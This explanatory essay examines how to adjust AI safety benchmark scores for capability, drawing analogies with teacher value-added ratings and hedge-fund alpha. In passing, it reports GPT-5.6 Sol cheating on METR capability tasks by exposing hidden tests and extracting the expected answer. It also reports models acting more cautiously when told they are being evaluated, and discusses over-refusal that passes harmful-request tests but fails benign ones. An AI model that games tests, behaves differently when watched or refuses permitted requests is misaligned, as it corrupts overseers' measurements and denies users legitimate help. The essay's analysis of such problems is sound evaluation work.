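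The Supreme Court, Albany County, in *Matter of Lederman v King* (2016), found the score and rating for 2013–14 "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for an official decision without a sound basis. (In New York State, the Supreme Court is a trial court.) The judge gave five reasons:

- detailed evidence of bias against teachers at both ends of the range, with high-scoring or low-scoring pupils
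- the disproportionate effect of a small class with many high-scoring pupils
- the inability of high-scoring pupils to show as much growth as others
- the unexplained fall from 14 to 1
- the fixed percentages in each category, which didn't depend on whether pupils in general did better or worse

He called the last reason the most telling. He also said the state had given too little detail about the comparison with 100 similar teachers to allow a reasoned analysis of it.

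The court set aside only that one score and rating. It declined to rule on the growth model as a whole, because the state had already suspended the model's use in employment decisions, planned to replace it and created a way for teachers to appeal. The decision therefore didn't establish that value-added models are unlawful or that a ceiling always makes them unfair. The judge also didn't estimate how much of Lederman's low score came from the ceiling, which would take an experiment.

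### How low a ceiling has to be before it matters

Koedel and Betts (2009), in *Value-Added to What?*, imposed artificial ceilings on real pupils' test scores. They used mathematics scores from San Diego on the Stanford 9, a national test on which only 0.04% of the pupils got the maximum score. Their main sample contained 30,354 fourth-graders and 596 teachers. They first estimated each teacher's value-added from the original scores. Then they chose a cut-off, lowered every score above it to the cut-off and estimated value-added again. A cut-off at the median, for example, gave half the fourth-graders the same top score. They applied the same cut-off to the pupils' earlier scores.

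They repeated this with three regressions. The basic one compared teachers across the district, another added controls for the school, and the last compared each pupil's results in different years. The table gives the correlation between teachers' value-added with and without the ceiling.

| Percentile where the ceiling was placed | Basic regression | With school controls | Within pupils |
|---|---|---|---|
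| 95th | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 85th | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 75th | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 50th | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 33rd | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The ceiling did little harm to the ratings until it affected far more than a quarter of the pupils. Koedel and Betts call this encouraging, and it makes a ceiling less likely to explain most disputed ratings on ordinary tests. The lowest ceiling, at the 33rd percentile, resembled that of a minimum-competence test Texas used at the time. Of the teachers originally in the top fifth, only about half stayed there under that ceiling, and 14 to 17% dropped below the 60th percentile. Ratings fell most for teachers at more advantaged schools.

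The good result depends on how schools assign pupils to teachers. In San Diego, most classes were mixed in ability. The spread of earlier scores within a typical class was 81% of the spread across the whole district, compared with 99% under random assignment. Even with a fairly low ceiling, a typical teacher had many pupils below it, and their progress provided information about the teacher. Koedel and Betts note that a ceiling would change the rankings much more if schools sorted pupils strictly by ability.

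An AI model at the ceiling is closer to the sorted case. It has one overall score, and if that score is perfect, the model could not have done better on any part of the test. A teacher with 30 pupils, ten of them at the maximum, can still earn a higher rating through the other 20.

### What a ceiling does to the fitted line

A ceiling can also distort the regression if models within the support have reached it. If each of the 21 invented models were exactly on the line and the test's maximum were lowered from 100 to 75, all models with a capability of 144 or more would score 75. A straight line fitted to these scores would have a slope of 0.97 instead of 1.25. The residual would be −1.6 at a capability of 130, +2.4 at 144 and −3.4 at 150, even though every model is exactly as safe as the original trend implies. The most capable model would have the worst adjusted score because the analyst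 had fitted a straight line to a relation that bends at the ceiling.

Marder found an error of this kind in real teacher ratings, though the curve bent the other way. In New York City, pupils with very low scores tended to gain a lot the next year, and the expected gain fell steeply as the earlier score rose, then levelled off. A straight line through that curve is too low at both ends and too high in the middle. When Marder plotted the city's published value-added scores against the average earlier score of each teacher's pupils, he found a matching U shape. At its largest, the error was about half the usual estimate of the difference between teachers in the top and bottom quarters.

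The U shape means that teachers with very high-scoring pupils received better ratings than they should have, on average. This is the opposite of what Lederman's lawyers argued about the state's model, and it doesn't fit Abbott's rating either. Both women's complaints could still be justified, since this is only an average. But we can't assume that a value-added model always penalises the teachers of strong pupils, because the direction of the error depends on how the true relation curves.

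### Why a statistical correction is difficult

Statisticians call a score censored when the recorded value is only a limit on the real one. Tobit regression, one method for censored scores, treats a score at the ceiling as a minimum for the real score. It fits a line that makes the scores below the ceiling likely and also makes it likely that the remaining cases would reach or pass the ceiling. The invented model at 167 has a perfect score, so its residual is at least −3.75, and it may be safer than expected by an amount the test can't measure.

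Koedel and Betts used a tobit regression to estimate the value-added of whole schools, with a ceiling at the 33rd percentile on the current year's scores only. Estimates from an ordinary regression correlated at 0.78 with those from the uncensored scores, and the tobit regression raised this to 0.90. The correction worked well here because they had created the ceiling and knew exactly where it was.

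Real value-added models predict a pupil's current score from last year's score. Both tests have a ceiling, so either score may be censored. A ceiling on the current score flattens the regression line, because high scores come out too low. A ceiling on last year's score makes the line steeper, because pupils with very different starting points are recorded at the same maximum, and the strongest of them raise the average current score at that point.

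The 21 invented models, again placed exactly on the line, show how confusing this can be.

| What has a ceiling | Fitted slope |
|---|---|
| Neither measure | 1.25 |
| Safety only, at 75 | 0.97 |
| Capability only, at 145 | 1.44 |
| Both | 1.17 |

With both ceilings, the slope is close to the true value only because the two errors happen to cancel, and different ceilings would change how much they cancel. A tobit regression would correct for the ceiling on the safety scores but would still use the wrong capability scores.

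Subtracting last year's score from this year's doesn't help either, because a pupil who stays at the maximum has the same gain of zero as a mid-range pupil who made no progress.

Koedel and Betts also mention that real tests may have no sharp cut-off, since scores can bunch up gradually as questions run out, and that a correction based on the wrong cut-off can be badly biased. They add that as a ceiling gets lower, more teachers have no pupils below it. A correction therefore has the least data when it is most needed. Koedel and Betts recommend looking for a different test when the ceiling is severe.

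One advantage in adjusting AI safety scores is that the maximum score on a safety test is usually known exactly. If the capability measure has no ceiling, a tobit regression is a reasonable way to fit the line. It still assumes a particular shape for the relation between safety and capability beyond the ceiling, and it can't recover differences in safety between models with the same perfect score and the same capability.

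### Safety tests that models already pass

Benchmarks for AI models reach this stage quickly. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer distinguish between models. It cites a study that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used language-model benchmarks.

Plain requests for harmful help are an example from safety testing. In *ForesightSafety Bench* (2026), most frontier models almost never broke the rules when testers simply asked. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, had a violation rate of 0.00 in all six categories listed, including privacy, illegal activity and hate, which is a perfect 100 on a scale where higher is safer. One exception was DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with a violation rate of 11.67%.

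When the same researchers added jailbreaks, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale's rate rose to 45.33%, and the differences between models generally became much larger. A harder version of a test can thus reveal much of the difference between models that the easy version hid. But the Claude models' rates remained negligible, so even the version with jailbreaks reveals little about how they differ from one another.

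A ceiling can also affect only part of a benchmark. In the audit of agent-safety benchmarks by Wang and colleagues, 11 of 22 models refused every request under one prompt template. An adjusted score based on that template alone would rank those 11 models purely by capability.

### Scoring the items instead of the test

A percentage score weights every test item equally, although refusing to write an obvious threat is easier than spotting a harmful request inside a long, innocent-looking task. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams taken by people, estimates the difficulty of each item and the ability of each test-taker. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) applied it to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*. Two of the four researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced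 models.

They used the two-parameter model, in which the probability that model m gives the safe response to item j is

P = σ(a<sub>j</sub> × [θ<sub>m</sub> − b<sub>j</sub>])

The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula, but for whole benchmarks instead of single items. The model's ability is θ<sub>m</sub>, the item's difficulty is b<sub>j</sub>, and the slope a<sub>j</sub> is called the item's discrimination. "Ability" here means a tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards, such as refusing a harmful request.

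The ability scale has no upper limit, so a line that predicts θ from capability can never imply a pass rate above 100%. The method can also separate models with the same pass rate, because failing a sharply discriminating item lowers the estimate more than failing a weakly discriminating one. When models answer the same items, the difficulty of the items they fail does not affect the estimate.

The theory also gives a measure of how much an item reveals about a model, called its information:

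information = a<sub>j</sub>² × P × (1 − P)

A test item gives the most information about a model when the model has an even chance of passing it. That information is P × (1 − P), where P is the probability of passing. When P is 99%, the result is 0.0099 instead of 0.25, so it takes about 25 such items to give as much information as one well-matched item. For a very safe model, a benchmark with 500 items may therefore give only as much information as 20 well-matched items.

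None of this separates models with perfect scores. If a model passes every item, any increase in θ makes its answers more likely, so the best-fitting ability is infinite. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues avoid infinite values by assuming in advance that abilities follow a bell curve. But two models that pass all the same items still get the same θ, and a regression on capability again ranks them in reverse order of capability.

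A perfect score can also come from too much caution. A model that refuses everything would reach the ceiling on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which reward refusing harmful requests, but fail OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on the first two tended to do badly on the third, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three factors (strictness of refusal, truthfulness and harm in context) to explain 77% of the variance between models, and a single factor explained only 47%.

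Models may also behave more cautiously when they recognise a test. The researchers imitated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as careful as possible. When the instruction applied to every item, it raised the estimated ability by a median of 1.69, enough to increase the chance of passing a typical item (one with a discrimination of 1) from 50% to 84%. A check for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items while passing hard ones, caught only 35% of these runs. Comparing the result with the model's earlier ability estimate caught 84% of them, but a newly released model has no earlier estimate.

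Item response theory does make tests much shorter. About ten items, chosen one at a time to match the model's estimated ability, were enough to approximate the full scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies similar adaptive testing to six safety benchmarks. But if a benchmark is saturated, the short version has the same ceiling, because it can give a stronger model harder items only if the benchmark contains them.

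Even when a test includes items hard enough for a new model, their difficulty may be unknown. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed items on which all models gave the same result, because such items do not distinguish those models from one another. An item that every existing model fails might be ideal for testing the next one, but the data show only that it is too hard for all the existing models. The researchers checked their short tests on randomly chosen models from the same collection, and they do not claim that the same items will remain informative for future models.

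## When the capability measure itself reaches its limit

An adjusted score also depends on the new model's measured capability. If that number is wrong by d points and the line has slope b, then

calculated residual = correct residual − b × d

where d is positive when the capability is overstated. Suppose the invented model's capability is really 167 but the tests put it at 163. The expected safety score is then 98.75 instead of 103.75, and the residual is −6.75 instead of −11.75. The model looks five points safer for its capability than it should. With a negative slope, the same mistake makes the model look less safe.

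An error in the capability index distorts the new model's residual if the error is larger for that model than for the old ones. This is likely when the tests contain few problems that the new model can't solve. If the index instead put every model four points too low, the line would shift with them and the residuals would stay the same.

Sometimes the tests give only a minimum for capability. If the slope is positive, the expected safety score then has a minimum too, so the residual has a maximum. For example, if we know only that the invented model's capability is at least 160, its expected safety score is at least 95, and its actual score of 92 gives a residual of at most −3. If its safety score were also perfect, that score would be only a minimum, and the data would no longer limit the residual in either direction.

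### Time horizons longer than the test tasks

The best-known capability figures for new models come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of their successful attempts to get each task's length. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve relating the agent's chance of success to task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

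Estimating a model's time horizon requires some tasks that the model usually passes and some that it usually fails. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little basis for an upper limit on its horizon. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

Claude Mythos Preview was even harder to measure. METR put its horizon at 16 hours or more, but only 5 of the 228 tasks were that long, and the interval ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. When METR added the model to its chart in May 2026, it also added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

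This uncertainty about the time horizon also makes the adjusted safety score uncertain. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon when the index began. At that rate, the interval for Mythos Preview, which covers 2.7 doublings, spans about 13 index points. If the invented models are on the same scale, the expected safety score could vary by 17 points, nearly as much as the 21-point spread among the four curves fitted earlier. This variation comes from uncertainty about the model's position on the horizontal axis and is separate from uncertainty about which curve to use.

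Estimates from outside METR didn't settle how long Mythos Preview's time horizon is. Before METR published its estimate, Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, predicted a horizon of 16 hours, using a regression of time horizons on overall capability scores. The regression explained 97.7% of the variation among 14 recent models, but the prediction for Mythos Preview was an extrapolation. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours, which is outside METR's interval.

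METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), its November 2026 update, includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to a report in The Information cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). Longer tasks raise the limit of what METR can measure, but they also introduce error. Paying experts to spend weeks on a test task is expensive, so the lengths of the longest tasks are more likely to be estimated than timed.

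### A model that cheats on the capability test

METR (2026) had to decide what counted as a success for GPT-5.6 Sol because it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its standard agent software. In some trial submissions, Sol included code that revealed a task's hidden tests. In another task, it extracted source code that gave the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated the horizon in two other ways. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 5 index points per doubling and the invented line's slope of 1.25.

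| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon (95% interval) | Doublings above 11.3 hours | Change in the residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 0 | 0 |
| Leave out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 2.7 | −17 |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | about 4.6 or more | −29 or lower |

METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust, and Sol's adjusted score may or may not require extrapolation depending on which one is used. A horizon of 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Sol would then be within the range of earlier models, but at 71 or 270 hours it would be well beyond that range.

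METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring honest work, but it can distort a safety score adjusted for capability. It lowers the model's measured capability and therefore its expected safety score, which raises the residual. Unless the safety benchmark also penalises cheating, a model that cheats more can look safer for its capability. Counting the attempts as successes can have the opposite effect, because it credits the model with solving problems it may only have got around.

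METR judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. This was a reasonable way to assess the immediate danger, but an analyst who uses the trend to estimate a model's capability is extrapolating its capability as well as its safety.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI agent must work out the rules and the goal without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results from two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes a model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that the model's developer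 designed.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers, and the Provider Adapter harness to see what a model can do with its developer's own tools. A regression needs the score from whichever harness the earlier models used. Astra's 99.9% was widely but mistakenly compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the outlet had done so too. Sol also did far better when the software kept the model's reasoning and condensed its history, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

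Another drawback of the Provider Adapter scores is that almost all of them are at the ceiling. On a logistic scale like that of the Epoch index, the distance between two scores on the same benchmark depends on their log-odds. Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 62.7% are 3.0 units of log-odds apart. Astra's scores of 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort are 2.7 units apart. That difference of 1.3 percentage points, in favour of the setting with less reasoning, would therefore imply almost as much extra capability as the gap between Sol and Astra. One such score would distort the Epoch index less, because the index combines several benchmarks.

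The reasoning setting affects a model's score even on a broad index. In one edition of Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 138.1 without extended thinking and 142.5 with a 32K-token budget for it. If an analyst takes the safety score from one setting and the capability score from the other, the residual moves by 5.5 points with the invented slope, almost one residual standard deviation. More reasoning doesn't always raise the score. GPT-5, for example, scored 149.6 at its high setting and 150.0 at medium.

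### How errors among the earlier models flatten the line

The earlier models' capabilities contain errors too, and these affect the line itself. Random errors make some models look more capable than they are. These models have the safety scores of weaker models, so they pull the right-hand end of the line down. Models that look less capable than they are pull the left-hand end up. On average, the result is

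fitted slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true capabilities and E is the variance of the errors.

Suppose the 21 invented models have true capabilities from 130 to 150, but the analyst measures each with a random error. The variance of the true capabilities, V, is 770/21, or 36.7. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 points, their variance, E, is 4, and the slope shrinks by about 10%, from 1.25 to 1.13.

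| Typical error | Loss of slope | Drop in expected score at 150 | Drop at 167 | Residual of the model scoring 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3% | 0.3 | 0.9 | −10.9 |
| 2 points | 10% | 1.2 | 3.3 | −8.4 |
| 4 points | 30% | 3.8 | 10.3 | −1.5 |

A measurement error of 2 points does little harm within the range of capability that the earlier models cover, where it shifts predictions by at most 1.2 points. The flatter line may even predict better there. A model measured at 150 is more likely to be a slightly weaker model that got lucky than a stronger one that got unlucky, because few of the models are stronger, and the flatter line allows for this. For the new model, measured at 167, using the flatter line has the same effect as lowering its capability to about 164 and using the original line. There is no good reason to make that particular correction for a model so far from the others,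 whose measurement error may be quite different.

An analyst who knows E can undo the flattening by dividing the fitted slope by V / (V + E). This correction assumes that the errors are random and unrelated to capability, but METR's revisions show that this isn't always true. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 grew by 1.25 or 1.85 doublings, depending on the version of GPT-4. If capability estimates spread out like this while safety scores stay the same, the slope falls, and dividing by V / (V + E) wouldn't correct for it.

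A smaller revision followed in March, after METR (2026) fixed a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The revision lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. A 20% fall is a third of a doubling, or about 2 points of expected safety on the invented line, which is minor compared with the uncertainty about Mythos Preview or Sol.

Errors in measured capability can also depend on who built the model. Developers sometimes tune models to do well on particular benchmarks, and Epoch AI mentions some evidence that this is more common for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The benchmarks would then overstate these models' capability, and if safety scores rise with capability, the models would look less safe for their capability than they are.

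### Which capability to adjust for

Even when time horizons are measured perfectly, the analyst has to choose whether to compare them in hours or in doublings. Suppose four models with horizons of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours have safety scores of 60, 65, 70 and 75. A line based on doublings fits them exactly, and a line based on hours fits them to within 2 points. The expected score for a new model with a horizon of 40 hours is 87 using doublings and 140 using hours.

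Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size like degrees Celsius. Epoch AI describes its capability index as linear, meaning that a 10-point gain should in theory be as impressive from 140 to 150 as from 100 to 110, but warns that other things we care about may not change linearly with it. Safety could easily be one of them. If Lewis is right, whether a plot of safety against capability gives a straight line or a curve depends partly on how the index's designers spaced its units.

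The index also depends on which tests it includes. In many of the tests that Ren and colleagues combined, such as MMLU, the model gives a single answer to a fixed question. METR's tasks and ARC-AGI-3 measure how well a model acts over many steps, often called agentic ability. A new model may have improved much more on one kind of test than on the other.

Suppose the invented model scores 157 on a knowledge index and 167 on an agentic one. For simplicity, assume the earlier models have the same scores and the same fitted line on both. With a safety score of 92, the invented model's residual is +0.75 on the knowledge index and −11.75 on the agentic index. By King and Zeng's rule of thumb, it has one close neighbour on the knowledge index and none on the agentic one.

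A knowledge index may also have a ceiling. If it can't go above 145, the six earlier models from 145 to 150 all score 145, and so does the new one. The refitted line then gives the new model an expected safety score of 78 and a residual of about +14. The new model appears to be within the range of the earlier models, but only because the index can't distinguish it from those six.

A real model's capability also varies across domains. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that scores 160 on its mathematics index and 155 overall, a gap that would change the expected safety score by about 6 points on the invented line. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* finds that the model's horizon is probably only 15 to 40 minutes when it can't write out its reasoning, and the model nearly saturates the tests used. GPT-6.2 Astra ties for the record on Epoch's general index, but TheZvi thinks it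 became less useful in many ways even as it became more intelligent (*AI #197*).

The gap between test tasks and real work may be larger still. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, agents at the company completed 46% of research tasks needing two to four hours of human work and 35% of those needing four to eight hours. These figures suggest a 50% horizon of a few hours at most, whereas the horizon reported for Astra on METR's tasks is a working week. Naam uses such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to argue that METR's chart overstates what models can do in practice, and that the gap between forecasts based on it and real work is widening.

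A constant gap would not change the adjusted scores, since every model would move by the same number of doublings. But if the gap between METR's measurements and real work is growing, the newest models' capabilities are the most overstated, and their residuals are too low on benchmarks where scores rise with capability. OpenAI's figures can't replace METR's in a regression because they cover only one company's agents doing that company's work.

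Tests of judgement would be closer to real work, but some are still so hard that they can't be used to tell models apart. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

The safety benchmark helps determine which capability index to use. A knowledge index suits a test of truthfulness, which depends partly on what a model knows. An index of agentic ability is more relevant to a test of whether agents misuse their tools, because a model that can't complete a harmful task may score well without being any safer. But METR has struggled to measure that kind of ability in the newest models.

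## A fund with no comparable funds, and a model with no comparable models

Analysts who rate investment funds also have to decide what to adjust for. The classic version of alpha, the part of a fund's return that known market risks don't explain, is Jensen's alpha, which takes its name from the economist Michael Jensen. The analyst collects a fund's monthly returns over several years and fits the line

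fund return − risk-free return = α + β × (market return − risk-free return) + ε

The risk-free return is what short-term government debt pays. The slope β measures how strongly the fund moves with the market, and ε is how far each month's return is above or below the line. The intercept α is the fund's alpha. Suppose the market beats government debt by 8% a year, and a fund with a β of 0.5 beats government debt by 7%. The fund's market exposure accounts for 0.5 × 8 = 4 points of that 7%, so its alpha is 3%.

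Later versions add more factors, which are the returns of mechanical strategies that anyone could follow, such as buying the shares of small companies and selling those of large ones. Ardia, Barras and colleagues (2022), in *Hedge Fund Performance under Misspecified Models*, work out what happens when the analyst leaves one out. With a single omitted factor, their result is

measured alpha = true alpha + exposure × unexplained return

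Here "exposure" is the fund's exposure to the omitted factor, and "unexplained return" is the part of that factor's average return that the included factors don't account for. If a fund has an exposure of 0.5 to a strategy that earns 6% a year for reasons unrelated to the market, a regression on the market alone adds 3 percentage points a year to the fund's alpha, even if the manager has no skill.

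A peer group is a partial remedy. If ten funds follow the same strategy and each earns 6% a year, an eleventh that also earns 6% has done nothing special. The analyst can conclude this without knowing which risk the strategy takes, because the group's average return already includes the reward for it. (Whether that reward is large enough is a separate question, which the group can't answer.)

The result depends on which funds are in the group. Hedge funds, lightly regulated funds for wealthy and institutional investors, choose whether to report to the commercial databases. *Institutional Hedge Funds* (2025) compares funds found only in those databases with funds found only in another source, PivotalPath. The PivotalPath funds had alphas 4.4 percentage points higher, and the usual factors explained less of the variation in their returns.

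Neither method works well for a new strategy. The known factors don't describe it, and there are no similar funds whose returns would reveal what is missing. Database categories can hide this problem. *Should hedge funds deviate from the benchmark?* (Panopoulou and Voukelatos, 2018) sorts the 96 strategy groups of one database into 12 styles, including "others". A fund in that category has a nominal peer group, but the funds in it may have little in common except that they fit no other style.

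### A fund that sells insurance against a crash

A put option on a share index gives its buyer the right to sell the index at a fixed price, called the strike. The option's seller collects a premium in return. If the index stays above the strike, the seller pays nothing, but if it falls below, the seller pays the difference.

*The Cost of Capital for Alternative Investments* (Jurek and Stafford, 2013) gives a real example. On 31 January 1996, the S&P 500 index of large American companies stood at 636.02. A put with a strike of 610 sold for $2.375, and the seller set aside $301.78 of capital to back it. A month later, the seller could buy the option back for $1.875. The $0.50 gain, together with interest on the capital, was a return of 0.6% for the month. If the index had instead fallen by 20% before the option expired, the seller would have lost nearly a third of the capital.

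A hypothetical fund beats the risk-free return by exactly 0.5% every month for five years, whatever the market does, so its measured β is zero and its measured alpha is 6% a year. In month 61, the market falls 20% and the fund loses 30%. After compounding, investors have nearly 6% less than if they had held government debt.

The regression changes too. Suppose the market's monthly return exceeded the risk-free return by an average of 0.6 percentage points over the first 60 months, with a standard deviation of 4 points.

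| | After 60 months | After 61 months |
|---|---|---|
| Measured β | 0 | 0.45 |
| Alpha per year | +6% | −1.4% |

Adding a single month of data changes the fund's estimated performance from excellent to poor, and its estimated market risk from none to a good deal. That month has a leverage of 0.31, compared with an average of 0.03, because its market return was far from those of the other months.

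If the fund loses 30% once every 61 months on average, it earns nothing beyond the risk-free return in the long run. But if these losses come at random, 37% of five-year periods contain none, and a fund rated on one of those periods has an alpha of 6%, even though its strategy never changed.

This is another form of the curve error in the regression of safety on capability. The option seller's return is flat across the range of market returns seen in ordinary months and drops steeply when the market's return falls below that range. A horizontal line fits the 60 ordinary months perfectly, but those months contain no information about the drop.

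Comparing a fund with its peers helps only if at least one of them has been through a crash. Ten option-selling funds that all started after the last crash would all have clean records, and comparing them wouldn't show how any of them would fare in the next one. Older funds are more useful. Jiang and Kelly (2012), in *Tail Risk and Hedge Fund Returns*, found that the hedge funds hit hardest in the crisis of 1998 also did predictably worse than their peers in 2007–2008. They also found that funds that lose value when the risk of extreme losses is high earned over 6% a year more than funds protected against it, after controlling for the usual factors. An analyst using only those factors would have counted the difference as alpha.

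### What option-like returns do to alpha

Real funds resemble the invented one. Agarwal and Naik (2004), in *Risks and Portfolio Decisions Involving Hedge Funds*, compared hedge fund returns with those of option strategies and found that many funds investing in shares have payoffs like a put seller's. They warn that judging a portfolio by the average and variance of its returns, as is commonly done, underestimates the risk of rare large losses.

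Trend-following funds, which buy what has been rising and sell what has been falling, have the opposite pattern of returns. *The Risk in Hedge Fund Strategies* (Fung and Hsieh, 2001) found that lookback straddles explained these funds' returns better than ordinary market indices did. A lookback straddle is an option that pays the difference between the highest and lowest prices over a period, so its owner gains from a large move in either direction.

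The direction of the curve affects the alpha. *Gamma Trading Skills in Hedge Funds* (2018) describes regressions that include the square of the market return, so that the fitted relation can bend. It finds average alphas of 0.60% to 0.95% a month for funds whose returns bend downwards, like a put seller's, and of −0.40% to −0.27% for funds whose returns bend upwards. Alpha is the regression's intercept, which is the expected return in a month when the market return is zero. Option sellers do well in such a month and option buyers lose the premium, so alpha is a poor measure of skill for either.

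Jurek and Stafford measured how much the benchmark matters for hedge funds as a whole. From 1996 to 2010, a broad index of hedge fund returns beat the risk-free return by 6.3% a year after fees. They built four simple strategies that sell S&P 500 puts at different strikes, and varied the borrowing so that each strategy's average return matched the index's return before fees. The put strategies also had losses like the index's in 1998 and 2008, while portfolios built from the usual linear factors looked very different.

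Matching the average return can't show whether that return was adequate, because the matching itself makes the gap close to zero. Jurek and Stafford therefore calculated the return that an investor should require for taking a put seller's risks. The required return depends on how much of the investor's wealth is exposed, because a large loss hurts more when it affects half the portfolio. The figures in the table are theirs, except the alpha for a very small holding, which is 6.3 minus 4.1.

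| Benchmark | Required return above the risk-free return | Alpha after fees |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line on the share market | 3.0% | +3.3% |
| Put selling, very small holding | 4.1% | +2.2% |
| Put selling, 35% of the portfolio | 6.9% | −0.6% |
| Put selling, 50% of the portfolio | 8.7% | −2.5% |

The last two alphas are not statistically distinguishable from zero. The benchmark's curve removes only 1.1 points of alpha. The rest of the reduction comes from the assumption that investors put a third or half of their wealth into such funds, as some university endowments did.

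The usual checks of fit didn't reveal a problem with the linear factor models. These models explained 68% to 82% of the variation in the index's quarterly returns, while the put strategies explained only about half. Adding a put-selling factor to the linear models didn't reliably improve them, so an analyst choosing the best fit would have kept them as they were.

Jurek and Stafford then chose the benchmarks using only data from January 1996 to June 2003, a mostly calm period, and tested them on the following seven and a half years, which included the crash of 2008. For twelve types of fund that invest mainly in shares, they checked whether the errors averaged zero and whether they followed a bell curve. The linear models failed both tests for ten of the twelve types. The put strategies never failed both, and failed the test of the average only once. Both kinds of benchmark fitted worse for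 other types of fund, such as those that trade on broad economic trends.

The published version, Jurek and Stafford (2015), extended the period to 2012. Traditional models still gave alphas of 6% to 10% a year before fees, and the index was still not reliably distinguishable from mechanical put selling.

Agreement among benchmarks doesn't protect against this kind of error. Ardia and colleagues estimated alphas for more than 20,000 hedge funds from 1994 to 2016. Five standard models gave an average of about 2.4% a year, and the market factor alone gave 2.6%. They then added five other factors to the market factor. The most important were carry (buying assets that pay well if prices stand still), trend following, and variance (related to the risk that option sellers take). The average alpha fell to −0.2%. The five standard models had given similar results because they all left out much the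 same risks.

Researchers could identify these risks because many funds had taken them for years. A fund with a new strategy might be exposed to a sixth risk, and its alpha would include all of the return it earned for taking that risk.

### Unusual funds

An investor might still take the view that an unusual strategy is a good sign, since a manager with original ideas has no reason to copy the others. Sun, Wang and Zheng (2012), in *The Road Less Traveled*, tested this with a Strategy Distinctiveness Index:

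distinctiveness = 1 − correlation with the average return of funds in the same style

A fund scores 0 if its returns move exactly with its group's returns, and 1 if the two are unrelated. The highest-scoring fifth of funds beat the lowest-scoring fifth by 3.5% in the following year, after adjustment for risk.

Panopoulou and Voukelatos came to nearly the opposite conclusion with data on 9,533 funds from 1994 to 2015. They measured how far a fund's return was from its group's average and divided this by the average distance for the group. The funds furthest from their group had the highest returns and alphas, but their alphas also varied much more. When they divided each fund's average alpha by its standard deviation, the unusual funds did worse. The unusual funds also had lower alphas once they controlled for other fund characteristics.

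Part of the disagreement may come from the difference between the two measures. A fund that borrows money to double every bet its peers make is perfectly correlated with them, so its distinctiveness is zero by the first measure. The second measure usually places such a fund far from the group, so it counts some funds as distinctive that only take more of the ordinary risk.

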